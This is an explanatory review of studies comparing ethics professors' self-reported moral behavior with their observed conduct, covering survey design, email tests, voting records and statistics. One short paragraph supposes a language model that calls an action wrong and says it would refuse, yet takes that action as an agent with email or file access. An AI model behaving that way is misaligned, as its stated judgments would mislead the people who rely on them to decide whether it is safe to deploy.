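# Self-reported and observed moral behavior in studies of moral knowledge

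## What these studies ask and what they measure

Studies of moral knowledge test whether people who understand more about right and wrong also behave better. Some treat professional training in ethics as moral knowledge, while others use a single ethics lesson or a score on a reasoning scale. They differ as much in how they measure behavior, and that choice can change the answer. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) reports a 2009 survey of professors in five American states, about half of whom claimed to reply to every student email. Schwitzgebel and Rust had also sent many of the same professors three emails that appeared to come from students. Of the 122 tested professors who claimed to reply to every student email, only 31% had answered all three.

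A survey alone would not have revealed this, and much of psychology relies only on surveys. In *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements*, Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007) reviewed the 38 studies in one 2006 issue of the leading journal of social and personality psychology. None observed behavior directly, unless one counts participants choosing which of two photographed people should interview them. One issue is a small sample, but they also coded 304 studies published between 1966 and 2006, using generous rules for what counted as behavior. The share of studies that included any behavior had dropped sharply by 1986 and kept falling.

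### A ladder of evidence

Suppose Nadia is an accountant whose office collects money for a food bank. There are at least eight ways a researcher could try to measure how generous she is.

| Kind of evidence | In Nadia's case | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | She rates giving to the food bank 8 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good) | What she judges to be good, or is willing to say she does |
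| Intention | She says she will give $200 this year | What she plans |
| Self-report | She says she gave $200 last year | What she remembers and is willing to disclose |
| Hypothetical choice | Asked to divide an imaginary $10 with the food bank, she gives it $6 | What she expects of herself in a situation the researcher describes |
| Incentivized choice | With a real $10, and a researcher who carries out her decision, she gives $3 | What she does at some cost to herself, in one artificial task |
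| Observation | An assistant in the lobby sees her put money in the collection box on two days out of five | What she did at that place and time |
| Record | The food bank's receipts show $120 from her last year | What she did over a long period, so far as someone wrote it down |
| Opinion of colleagues | Four colleagues give her an average of 7 out of 10 for generosity | Her reputation among people who see part of her life |

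The first four rows rely on what Nadia says. Intentions and hypothetical choices are also self-reports in a broad sense, since she is reporting what she will or would do. For some purposes, self-report is the right evidence. As Schwitzgebel and Rust point out, there is hardly any other way to learn a person's moral attitudes, and there are no records of how often professors call their mothers. Questions can also cover situations that researchers could not stage in a laboratory. One item on a personality questionnaire is whether people would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person’s Overall Moral Goodness*, cite this item as an example of how self-report can capture motives that behavior alone leaves unclear.

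People do not always report their past behavior accurately or act as they say they will, and their answers alone don't show when they are wrong. Baumeister and colleagues say that researchers cannot tell how accurate such answers are unless they also measure the behavior. Studies of intentions often don't do this. *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, a systematic review, covered ten studies, four of which measured behavior only through clinicians' own reports. In such studies, a match between intention and behavior may show only that clinicians gave consistent answers.

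Using real money means that generosity costs participants something, but the task is still artificial and its meaning can be unclear. If Nadia keeps $7 of her $10, she may be selfish, or she may have a medical bill to pay. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite work by Carlson and Crockett in which 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main motive for keeping a bonus payment instead of donating it. Bollich et al. (2015) regard self-reports as an inadequate substitute for measured moral behavior, but they also criticize laboratory measures because people may not act in the laboratory as they do every day, which is a serious defect for studying how people differ from one another.

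Observed behavior here means conduct that a researcher establishes without relying on the subject's word, whether by watching, by a test such as the student emails, or from records. Its advantage is that it leaves little to interpretation. A receipt for $120 shows that Nadia gave $120, but not why she gave it, and it misses the cash she put in the lobby box and anything she sent to other charities. Records also have gaps because people kept them for other purposes. Schwitzgebel and Rust wanted complete voting histories since 2000 to compare with their survey, but they could assemble them for only 88 respondents, none from California, which did not supply data on local elections.

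Colleagues' opinions don't fit neatly on the ladder. They aren't distorted by Nadia's wish to look good, but her colleagues have never seen her bank statements, and they may like her. The people who know someone best also tend to be fond of them, so they are rarely the most impartial judges. Sun and Schwitzgebel report that informants tend to rate people even more favorably than people rate themselves. To deal with this, *What is the moral person like?*, by Pringle, Sun and Carlson, separates what a person and their informants agree on from what only the person believes and what only the informants believe. The last of these is reputation in the strict sense, which may have little to do with conduct.

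How useful a measure is depends on the question, so the order of the rows in the table is not a ranking. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* compared measures among French students in low-income schools. The behavioral task predicted related outcomes less well than the questionnaires did. Teachers' reports, which researchers had expected to be the worst method, correlated most strongly with behavior and school results. Teachers watch their students for months, while the task recorded a single performance.

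### Three questions that come apart

Studies of moral knowledge are often summarized as testing whether ethics "works", which covers at least three different questions: whether more knowledgeable people behave better, whether they act more consistently with their own moral views, and whether they describe their own conduct accurately.

Here are two invented people, with the share of income each thinks people should give to charity, the share each says they gave last year, and the share each gave according to complete records.

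| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks one ought to give | 5% | 1% |
| Says they gave | 3% | 2% |
| Gave, according to records | 3% | 1% |

A finding on one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. If giving more is better, Ana behaves better than Ben. But Ben is more consistent, since he gives exactly what he thinks he should and Ana gives two points less than she thinks she should. Ana's report is more accurate, because it matches the records, while Ben claims twice what he gave. If Ana had claimed 5%, she would still have been more generous than Ben, but her report would have been less accurate than his.

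Each question also needs its own data. To judge who behaves better, a researcher needs evidence of conduct and a standard for judging it, and people may disagree about the standard. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* gives the example of travel: some people see the choice between car and train as a moral one because of its effect on the environment, and others give it no moral thought. To measure attitude-behavior consistency, meaning how closely conduct follows stated attitudes, a researcher needs a stated attitude and a measure of conduct for the same person, but does not have to judge whether the attitude is right. Measuring accuracy requires a self-report and an independent check on it, which is why so few studies can assess it.

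The distinction between conduct and consistency also matters for theory. Schwitzgebel and Rust describe four simple views of how philosophical reflection affects people. On what they call the booster view, people discover moral truths through reflection and act on them, so ethicists should behave better and more consistently than comparable professors. On the rationalization view, ethicists should also be more consistent, but because reflective people adjust their principles to fit what they were going to do anyway. Their conduct may be no better, or it may be worse if a clever justification frees them to act on a bad impulse. On the third view, people discover moral truths through reflection, but their conduct doesn't change. Ethicists would then behave like everyone else and might even look less consistent, because they have lost the excuses that keep other people's principles close to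 their habits. On the fourth view, reflection changes neither conduct nor attitudes.

High consistency is therefore weak evidence of moral improvement. Ben could have reached his by talking himself down from 5% to 1%.

All four predictions depend on two assumptions that Schwitzgebel and Rust make explicit: that ethicists reflect more, or more skillfully, on the moral questions in their own lives, and that they resemble the comparison professors in every other respect relevant to moral conduct. If people with weaker moral feelings were drawn to ethics and reasoning then raised their conduct to average, ethicists would behave no better than the other professors even though reflection had improved their behavior.

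### The statistics in plain words

A *correlation*, written *r*, expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at 1 the plotted points lie exactly on a rising line. If four people rate the goodness of giving at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and give $10, $20, $30 and $40 in that order, the correlation is 1. If they give $20, $10, $40 and $30 instead, it drops to 0.6.

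Squaring the correlation gives the *variance explained*, here 0.36, or 36%. If you guessed each gift in the second case knowing only the average, $25, the squared errors would add up to 500. Guessing from the straight line that best relates gifts to ratings would reduce that total to 320, which is 36% less. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, report a correlation of 0.36 between ethicists' stated attitudes to voting and their recorded voting rates. That was much higher than the 0.01 for professors outside philosophy, but it explains only about 13% of the variance.

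A correlation also does not reveal exaggeration that everyone shares. If every professor claimed twice what they gave, claims and gifts would correlate perfectly, even though every professor who gave anything had overstated the amount. Judging whether people describe themselves accurately therefore requires looking at the size of the errors as well as *r*.

Studies examine a limited number of people, so researchers report a result with a *confidence interval*, a range of values for the true figure that fit the data reasonably well. They usually calculate it so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true figure. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared philosophers on the programs of professional conferences and found that 74% of those in ethics sessions had paid the registration fee, against 76% in other sessions. The interval for the difference ran from 5.7 percentage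 points lower for the ethics group to 2.8 points higher. The data are consistent with no difference or a small one in either direction, but they rule out, with fair confidence, that the ethicists' payment rate was ten points higher.

*Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it. If Nadia puts money in the lobby box on a random half of working days, two assistants who each watch her on a different day will agree about her only half the time, although her habits have not changed. An assistant who watches for twenty days has about a 95% chance of seeing her give on between 30% and 70% of them. A single act is therefore unreliable evidence of a habit. *Self report and behavioral measures* (2020) describes behavioral tasks in general as typically low in reliability and questionnaires as often high in it.

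*Validity* is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Watching the lobby box for two hundred days would give a very reliable figure, but if Nadia also gave $600 a year by bank transfer, that figure would still be a poor measure of her generosity. Validity comes in degrees and depends on what one wants to conclude. Sun and Schwitzgebel give the example of a study of whether philosophy teaching leads students to eat less meat. Meat purchases are a good enough measure for that purpose, even if they reveal almost nothing about how good the students are as people.

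The biggest threat to the validity of self-reports about morality is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. This bias grows with the stakes. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study by Anglim and colleagues that compared people who filled in a personality questionnaire as part of a job application with people who filled in the same questionnaire only for research. Applicants scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average applicant above roughly 80% of the research group. Unless employers happened to attract unusually fair people, much of the gap must come from applicants overstating their fairness.

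Researchers could still rank people correctly if everyone inflated their self-ratings to the same degree, but there is reason to doubt that people do. In another study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, Sedikides and colleagues found that prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community for kindness, honesty and trustworthiness, with law-abidingness the only exception. People with high standards may rate themselves harshly or think it immodest to claim much virtue. At worst, better people report lower scores, and a larger sample then makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

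The same distinction between words and conduct arises for AI systems. A language model can rate an action as wrong and predict that it would refuse to take it, but may still take it when working as an agent with access to email or a company's files. Anyone who relies on a model's answers to judge whether it is safe to deploy needs to know how well those answers predict its behavior.

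## Choosing whom to compare and which conduct to count

Researchers have no direct measure of moral knowledge, so they study people they expect to have more of it than others: professional ethicists, students who have just had an ethics lesson, or people who score high on a scale of reasoning or wisdom.

Ethicists are the natural choice if moral knowledge comes from long study. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics center, reports that people who examine right and wrong for a living are no better than average, though it calls the expectation that they would be better almost self-evident. Schwitzgebel and Rust counted philosophy professors as ethicists if their web pages listed ethics as a research interest. Klugman, in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, objects that this excludes most people in bioethics, who come from fields such as medicine, law and literature.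 Some of them help patients and doctors with real decisions. If people improve by handling real cases, a sample of philosophy professors will miss that effect.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a career in ethics, but they can randomly choose which students get a lesson in it, so that the two groups are alike on average before the lesson starts. However, such a study relies on the assumption that one lesson gives students enough knowledge to affect what they do, and its result may not apply to people who have studied ethics for decades.

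Researchers can give anyone a scale of reasoning or wisdom, or an older test that places people at a stage of moral judgment. Using them assumes that people reason about their own lives as they do on the test. High scorers may also be older or better educated than low scorers, and some may know what a wise answer sounds like.

### What reflection might do to conduct

Schwitzgebel and Rust compare four views of reflection: that it improves conduct (the *booster* view), that it fits people's principles to their habits (*rationalization*), that it reveals moral truths without changing conduct (*motivationally ineffectual discovery*), and that it changes nothing (the *epiphenomenalist* view).

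They also divide rationalization into two kinds. Suppose a professor is tempted to keep a library book and finds a principle that excuses keeping it. The rationalization is *inert* if she would have kept the book anyway, and *toxic* if she keeps it only because she found the excuse.

| View | Ethicists' conduct, compared with other professors' | Ethicists' attitude-behavior consistency |
|---|---|---|
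| Booster | Better | Higher |
| Epiphenomenalist | The same | The same |
| Inert rationalization | The same | Higher |
| Toxic rationalization | Worse | Higher |
| Motivationally ineffectual discovery | The same | Possibly lower |

If ethicists behave like everyone else, the views in three of the five rows are still possible, so researchers need to measure attitudes as well as conduct. Rust and Schwitzgebel's (2013) survey in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* found that ethicists held stricter views than other professors on eating meat and giving to charity, without clearly behaving better. People who only adjusted their principles to suit their habits would probably not end up with strict principles and ordinary habits. The voting results look more like inert rationalization, since ethicists voted no more often than others but their attitudes matched their voting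 records more closely. None of the views fits all the data.

Reflection could also have large effects that cancel out. A professor might reason her way into voting in a mayoral runoff one day and into keeping a library book the next. If good and bad effects were equally common, average conduct would not change. If reflection made some ethicists much better and others much worse, their scores would be more widely spread. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for this and found the same spread in every group. That is some evidence against such a split among ethicists, but not against both effects in the same person.

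### Testing the two assumptions

The predictions in the table still depend on the assumptions that ethicists reflect more on moral questions in their own lives and otherwise resemble the professors in the comparison groups.

The evidence on how much ethicists reflect is only indirect. Of the ethicists who answered the survey, 47% worked in applied ethics, which deals with issues such as abortion and poverty, and 35% in metaethics, which asks, for example, whether there are moral truths at all. Some worked in both. If practical reflection improves people, applied ethicists should behave better than other ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no significant difference, but the subgroups were small. Ethicists seemed to have more opinions about everyday conduct than professors outside philosophy. On average, they rated 1.8 of nine actions as morally neutral, while the professors outside philosophy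 rated 2.7 as neutral.

However, ethicists may hold moral opinions without applying them. *Why Aren't Ethicists More Ethical* (2019), a post on the Blog of the APA by a philosopher who teaches ethics, suggests that the way people think when they are trying to prove something may explain why research doesn't make ethicists more ethical. Ethicists may also reflect seriously on only a few practical topics. Rust and Schwitzgebel call this the narrow principles model, and it would explain why audiences at environmental ethics sessions left less litter than other conference audiences. But that result rests on 67 people, two of whom left trash, and tidy people may be more likely to choose environmental ethics.

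Ethicists may have differed from other people before they entered the field. Rust and Schwitzgebel consider the possibility that ethicists use reasoning to make up for weaker moral feelings. If so, ethicists should behave better than others where ordinary intuition is a poor guide and worse where it is a good one, as it perhaps is in everyday politeness. This is still speculation, and a proper test would follow people from before they chose their field.

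Differences in gender are easier to check. Women made up 28% of the ethicists, 17% of the other philosophers and 35% of the professors outside philosophy, and in each group women reported eating meat at roughly half to three-fifths as many meals as men did. By a rough calculation from these figures, if ethicists had the same share of women as other philosophers, the gap between the two groups would shrink from about 0.4 meat meals a week to about 0.15. Meat was the only issue on which Schwitzgebel and Rust found significant differences between men and women.

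The choice of comparison group can also change the result. About two-thirds of ethicists said they had given at least 3% of their income to charity, well above the 42% of other philosophers who said so but close to the 63% of professors in other departments. Other philosophers share the ethicists' training, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of specializing in ethics, but they may also have absorbed a good deal of ethics themselves. Professors in other departments have probably absorbed less, but they may use the rating scale differently. Of these professors, 92% gave stealing $1,000 from a host the worst possible rating, compared with 74% of ethicists and 65% of other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust suspect that philosophers, who are used to thought experiments about murder, save the worst rating for worse deeds, so they relied mainly on whether people called an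 action bad, neutral or good.

Klugman also raises the possibility that being a professor is what shapes people's norms and conduct. A study that compares only professors cannot test this.

### Does ethics aim to improve anyone?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to expect ethicists to behave any differently. Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German ethicist, wrote inspiring moral works and had predatory affairs with students. According to a story in Schwitzgebel's *Does It Matter If Ethicists Walk the Walk?* (2023), when an admirer asked about the contrast, Scheler replied that a sign pointing to Boston doesn't have to go there. On this view, ethicists are scholars, like chemists, and people should judge them by their arguments.

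In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel (2013) imagines an ethicist who teaches that eating meat is wrong and then buys a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. One defense is that her university pays her, like her colleagues, to teach and write, so it would be unfair to demand that she also set a moral example. Another is that if she had to live by her conclusions, she would have a motive to avoid demanding ones. For example, a parent with a college fund to protect is not an impartial judge of whether the wealthy should give most of their money away.

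In reply, one can cite Aristotle, who said that people study ethics in order to become good, and the Stoics and Confucius, who invited others to judge their teaching by how they lived. *The obligation to live as one teaches* (2013), a philosopher's response to the research on ethicists, holds that the point of knowing right from wrong is to act on it. A summary of Schwitzgebel's position in Daily Nous (2017), a news site for philosophers, accepts that the freedom to reach demanding conclusions is valuable. But it adds that ethicists who keep their views apart from their lives lose a source of insight, because trying to live by a demanding principle helps one understand it. Some academic ethics also concerns practical questions, and *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) points to Kant on lying and Peter Singer on charity.

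The effects of studying ethics matter more to a researcher than its aims. Years of moral argument could change people who never meant to improve, just as walking to work makes people fitter even if they only want to get there. The objection still limits what a null result can show. If many ethicists deliberately keep their work apart from their lives, their conduct is poor evidence about people who study ethics to live better.

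### Which conduct counts as good

Doctors mostly agree on what a healthy person is like, but philosophers have no such agreement about a good person, as the Blog of the APA essay points out. Any list of good conduct will therefore include norms that some people reject. For example, more than 80% of the professors surveyed rated voting as good, but the philosopher Jason Brennan has questioned the usual view that it is a duty. About two-thirds rated paying dues to one's academic society as good, and nearly all the rest rated it neutral. The groups differed most on eating meat, which 60% of ethicists rated as bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments.

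One option is to count the conduct that most philosophers favor. Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each person a point for each of seven kinds of conduct favored by most philosophers in the survey, such as voting at least once a year and having eaten no mammal meat at the last evening meal. The three groups averaged between 4.3 and 4.5 points. Without the two most disputed items, meat and society dues, they averaged between 2.8 and 3.1 out of five. The differences between groups could be due to chance in both cases, so including the disputed items did not change the result.

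They could have, because a majority depends on who is in the group. Based on the percentages above, roughly 52% of all the philosophers rated eating meat as bad, but only about 43% of all the professors did. There is therefore a majority norm against eating meat only if philosophers alone are counted.

Researchers can judge people by their own moral views, but this measures whether they act consistently with those views, and low standards are easier to meet than high ones. Alternatively, researchers can count only conduct covered by norms that nobody disputes, such as the norm against stealing. Almost everyone obeys some of these norms, so people differ little on those. This choice also excludes the hard cases in which studying ethics is most likely to matter. Rust and Schwitzgebel had most hoped to find a difference in meat-eating and charitable giving because ethicists discuss them so much.

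Here is an invented example with ten ethicists and ten chemists. Nine of the ethicists think eating meat is wrong, and six of those nine eat none. Two of the chemists think it is wrong, and both eat none. Everyone else eats meat. All twenty think people should repay small loans promptly, which seven ethicists and eight chemists do.

| Scoring rule | Ethicists | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| The ethicists' majority view, so that meat and loans both count | 13 of 20 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
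| The chemists' majority view, or undisputed norms only, so that only loans count | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Each person's own view | 13 of 19 (68%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |

The ethicists compare favorably under the first rule and unfavorably under the other two, although no one's behavior has changed. A researcher should therefore choose the rule before seeing the data and report whether another rule would change the result.

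Cutoffs need the same care. In the voting records, ethicists and other philosophers both averaged about 1.1 votes a year. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust applied a norm of at least one vote a year, 38% of ethicists fell short, compared with 32% of other philosophers. That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't appear in the averages.

Researchers also have to decide whether to score conduct by how good it is or by whether it is permissible. Rust and Schwitzgebel give the example of someone who stays on the couch while their spouse washes the dishes. They know that helping would be better, but wonder whether they may skip it tonight. If reflection makes people better at answering that question, they may do fewer wrong things without doing more admirable ones. A scale that gives a point for every good deed would miss this improvement.

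A fair score also has to allow for people who cannot follow a norm. Klugman raises the cases of people who don't call their mothers because their mothers are dead and people who don't give blood because the rules exclude them. The American survey allowed for both. It asked the first group about the last two years of their mothers' lives, and it let the second group say they were ineligible, as 38% of respondents did. Klugman's broader complaint, that the researchers chose the list of behaviors and never asked respondents whether it captured an ethical life, is harder to answer.

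The list of moral issues would be different in other cultures. Hou, Ding and Yu (2024) repeated the survey with professors in mainland China, adding three issues concerning Confucian virtues, and received 368 responses from the 4,482 professors they contacted. The Chinese professors mostly rated eating meat as neutral, so under the American scoring they would have lost marks for breaking a norm that few of them held. Professors within Western countries also differ. Schönegger and Wagner's *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), which repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, found ethicists more lenient than other professors on some issues.

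A borrowed list can also leave out what people care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* describes filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, as central to Confucian ethics. An earlier questionnaire on virtues had omitted it. Yu and Xie's *Measuring Virtues in Chinese Culture* developed one that covers seven traits prized in Confucian culture. The American survey's norm of calling one's mother monthly captures little of what filial piety demands. But adding filial piety to the list doesn't settle whether it is good. Bertrand Russell thought it was perhaps the weakest point in Confucian ethics. A Confucian researcher would give a son points for giving up his career to care for his father, though Russell might not have.

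## Asking people about their conduct and checking the answers

Once researchers have a list of behaviors, the easiest way to measure them is to ask people what they do. Schwitzgebel and Rust did this in a 2009 survey, published in 2014 as *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, and could also check some of the answers. They sent the survey to 980 professors, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel admits in a blog post, *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009), that the reminders they sent to get this 58% response rate came close to harassment.

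The professors first rated actions such as voting regularly or eating meat on a nine-point scale from very bad to very good, then answered questions about their own conduct. The online version had no back button, so nobody could soften a judgment after admitting to conduct that violated it. The researchers also checked the paper copies for altered ratings and found few.

This order leaves the opposite problem unsolved, because someone who has just rated ignoring student emails as bad has an added reason to claim that they answer them. Asking a random half of the sample about conduct first would show how much this matters, but everyone in this survey answered in the same order.

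Each questionnaire carried a code that let the researchers link it to voting records, the membership list of the American Philosophical Association (APA) and replies to test emails, without storing names. The codes also let them compare people who answered the survey with people who ignored it. Among the philosophers, 68% of those who answered belonged to the APA, compared with 52% of those who did not answer. Professors who answered also voted slightly more often (1.17 times a year against 1.03) and replied to slightly more of the three test emails (1.8 against 1.6). People who fill in a survey about morality are apparently a bit more dutiful than people who don't.

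### Pairing a vague question with a specific one

There are no records of what professors eat, so Schwitzgebel and Rust compared the professors' answers about eating meat with each other. They first asked a general question that was hard to answer accurately and easy to fudge, which was roughly how many meals or snacks a week included the meat of mammals. Then they asked whether the last evening meal had included any.

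Someone who eats meat at one meal a week has only a one in seven chance, or 14%, of having eaten it at their last evening meal, even if they always eat it at dinner. If half of these meals are lunches, the chance is 7%. Among the professors who reported one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

| General answer | Ate meat at last evening meal, if the general answer is exact and half to all meat meals are dinners | Said they ate meat at last evening meal |
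|---|---|---|
| One meat meal a week | 7–14% | 21% |
| Two | 14–29% | 30% |
| Three | 21–43% | 51% |

Rounding could explain part of this. A person who eats meat at three dinners a fortnight might write "1" but have a 21% chance of having eaten it last night, though other people presumably round up. The three rows also cover only 146 professors. But the error is in the same direction in every row, and the three groups of professors showed it about equally.

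Answers about blood donation showed a similar mismatch. People who said they gave blood about once a year would be expected to have last given it about six months before answering, on average, in the autumn of 2008. The average date they gave was in the spring of 2007. But professors who reported speaking to their mothers about once a month gave an average of 12 days since their last contact, close to what honest answers would produce.

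The specific answers could also be wrong, since nobody observed the dinners. The check detects inconsistency between the general and specific answers. Treating the general answer as the wrong one assumes that people are more truthful about last night than about a typical week. This is plausible, because last night is easier to remember and harder to reinterpret.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted each philosopher's suspicious answers of all kinds. A philosopher got a point, for example, for claiming APA membership without being on the list, or for claiming to answer every student email but not answering a test message. Reporting three or fewer meals with meat a week, but also reporting having eaten meat the night before, counted as well. In both groups of philosophers, 56% had at least one point and 15% had two or more. The researchers left the other professors out of this comparison because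 there were no membership lists to check their answers against.

Honest people will collect points by chance over several such tests, so this does not mean that 56% of philosophers lied. A professor who truthfully reports three meat meals a week, all of them dinners, has a 43% chance of getting a point on that question alone. If she truthfully says that she speaks to her mother about once a month, she gets another point whenever the last call was more than 30 days ago. The count is more useful for comparing groups that face the same tests, and here it gives no reason to think that ethicists are more candid than other philosophers.

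Asking people directly whether they had been dishonest revealed little, since only 2% to 4% of each group said yes. Surprisingly, philosophers with two or more suspicious answers condemned dishonesty in surveys more strongly than other philosophers did. Ethicists with that many suspicious answers rated it 2.8, on a scale where 1 is very bad, while other ethicists rated it 3.2. Perhaps people who want to look good exaggerate both their disapproval and how well they behave. If so, a strict stated attitude may reflect social desirability bias, and researchers can't treat it as a sign that someone's other answers are honest.

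### Membership and voting

The records allowed a more direct test on three issues.

| Conduct | What professors reported | What the records or tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of their main academic society (philosophers) | 78% | 68% |
| Voting in the November 2008 election | 98% | 96% |
| Elections voted in since 2000 (88 professors with full records) | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Answering student emails | 84% claimed to answer at least 95% | 1.8 of 3 test messages answered on average |

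The ten-point gap on membership looks modest only because most philosophers were members and had nothing to exaggerate. Among those not on the APA's list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of other philosophers claimed to be members. About 6% made the opposite error, denying membership although they were on the list. Some of these may have been retired professors who no longer paid dues but stayed on the list.

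The survey's best evidence for trusting self-reports comes from voting. Schwitzgebel and Rust cite earlier studies showing that Americans in general substantially overreport voting, but they found no such tendency among professors. However, turnout was 96% among the professors they could trace, compared with 62% among eligible Americans, so very few had a reason to misreport. Only six respondents admitted that they hadn't voted in 2008, while ten who said they had voted apparently had not. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the non-voters misreported. A few mistakes in matching names to records could produce the same result, but the professors' overall accuracy on voting is still weak evidence about how non-voters answer.

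The longer count shows another way an average can mislead. On average, the 88 professors with full records forgot roughly one election each, probably a local one or a runoff, yet 30 of them claimed more votes than the records showed. Individual errors that cancel out don't affect the group's average, but they still make it harder to tell whether people who value voting vote more.

### The email test

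The emails provide the clearest case of inaccurate self-report. Over almost a year, the researchers sent each professor up to three invented student messages. One asked about office hours, one about declaring a major and one about a future class. They ran the messages through spam filters beforehand, addressed each professor by name and counted any reply that wasn't automatic.

Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% (about 38) answered all three emails in the study. Another 39% answered two, 25% answered one and 4% answered none. The researchers had confirmed the addresses of all 122. A professor who answers 95% of student emails has an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of answering three in a row, so if all 122 had been that reliable, about 105 would have answered all three.

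Together they answered about 66% of the messages. If each of the 122 had a 66% chance of answering any given message, 29% would answer all three, 44% two, 23% one and 4% none, which is close to what happened. Three messages are therefore enough to show that the group claimed too much, but far too few to identify the professors who did, since someone who missed one message may usually reply reliably.

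This also helps explain why claimed and measured reply rates correlated at only .14, meaning the claims accounted for about 2% of the variance in replies. Three messages are a poor measure of each professor's habits, and the claims varied little, since most professors put themselves at 95% or above. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) call the correlation weak at best in a separate article on the emails, *Ethicists’ and Non-Ethicists’ Responsiveness to Student Emails*. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered about 64% of the test messages. That is barely above the average for everyone who took the survey.

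Some of the gap has an innocent explanation. Several respondents later told the researchers they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized, and nobody could have recognized the invented names. A professor who answers all her own students and ignores strangers could honestly have written 100%. The survey can't show how many professors read the question this way. Even if all of them did, a researcher with only the survey would have been misled about how professors treat students who write to them for the first time.

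The survey alone would also have suggested, falsely, that ethicists live by their principles more than professors outside philosophy do. The more an ethicist disapproved of ignoring student emails, the higher the reply rate they claimed, with a correlation of .38. Among professors outside philosophy the correlation was only .13, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. But attitude had no significant relationship with measured conduct in any group. Professors who thought it was bad to not consistently answer students' emails replied to 63% of the test messages, and those who didn't think so replied to 61%.

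The extra correlation in the survey is probably *shared-method inflation*, which arises when one person gives both measures in the same kind of answer. Someone who wants to seem conscientious, or believes they are, will tend to give a strict rating and report a high reply rate.

### Two measures of charity that disagree

Schwitzgebel and Rust had no records of what professors gave to charity, so they built a test into the survey. They promised half of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice, such as Oxfam or Doctors Without Borders, in return for a completed survey. The offer should make charitable people more likely to reply.

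| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they gave nothing in 2008 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Replied without the offer | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| Replied with the offer | 59% | 67% | 55% |

The philosophers outside ethics were the least generous group by their own reports but the most generous by the test, and they were the only group on which the offer had a detectable effect. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have confidently ranked them either first or last.

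Neither measure justifies that confidence. The offer's effect on the other philosophers is barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. From the published counts, the 95% interval for how much more they responded to the offer than the ethicists did is about −6 to +24 percentage points, so the ethicists may have responded slightly more.

Responding to an offer of $10 to charity for ten minutes' work may also say little about how generous people are over a year. Rust and Schwitzgebel doubt that it is a dependable measure of charity, though they are suspicious of the self-reports too. One worry was that people who might have replied as a favor would, given the offer, reply only if they thought the charity was worth their time. If so, people who replied to the offer should have valued charity more than people who replied without one. But the two groups rated giving almost identically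 and reported giving almost the same share of their income, 3.3% and 3.2%. Most professors seem to have ignored the offer.

### Strict views about meat and ordinary dinners

Ethicists' stricter views on meat show up in only some of their answers about what they ate.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Meat meals a week, by their own estimate | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
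| Said they ate no meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Said they ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

On the general question, the group that disapproved most of eating meat also reported eating the least. On the more specific question about dinner, ethicists fall between the other two groups, and the differences could be due to chance. The dinner estimates are also imprecise. The interval for the difference between ethicists and professors outside philosophy runs from 18.5 points lower to 2.2 points higher, so ethicists could eat a good deal less meat than those professors.

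Claims to eat no meat are more reliable than the weekly estimates. Only two of the 110 people who made that claim had eaten meat at their last evening meal. Strict vegetarianism may really be more common among ethicists. But if so, the ethicists who do eat meat had it at about half of their dinners, compared with about two-fifths for the other philosophers who eat it.

Sixty percent of ethicists rated eating meat as bad, and 37% had eaten it at their last evening meal, but these two figures don't show how many did what they condemned. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 37% of ethicists, and finding it requires comparing each person's answers to both questions. Among ethicists who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, which is about 16% of all ethicists. Among those who didn't rate it as bad, 52% had. Attitudes were clearly related to conduct, even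 though the group with the strictest attitudes did not report the fewest meat dinners. Some of the 16% may have objected only to eating meat *regularly*, since the question was about eating it regularly.

The gap between people's views on eating meat and what they ate is widest when the sample is split by sex and age as well. Of the female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated eating meat as bad, compared with 7% of the older men outside philosophy. Yet 38% of these younger women had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 37% of everyone else in the survey. There were only 26 of these women, so the true difference could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

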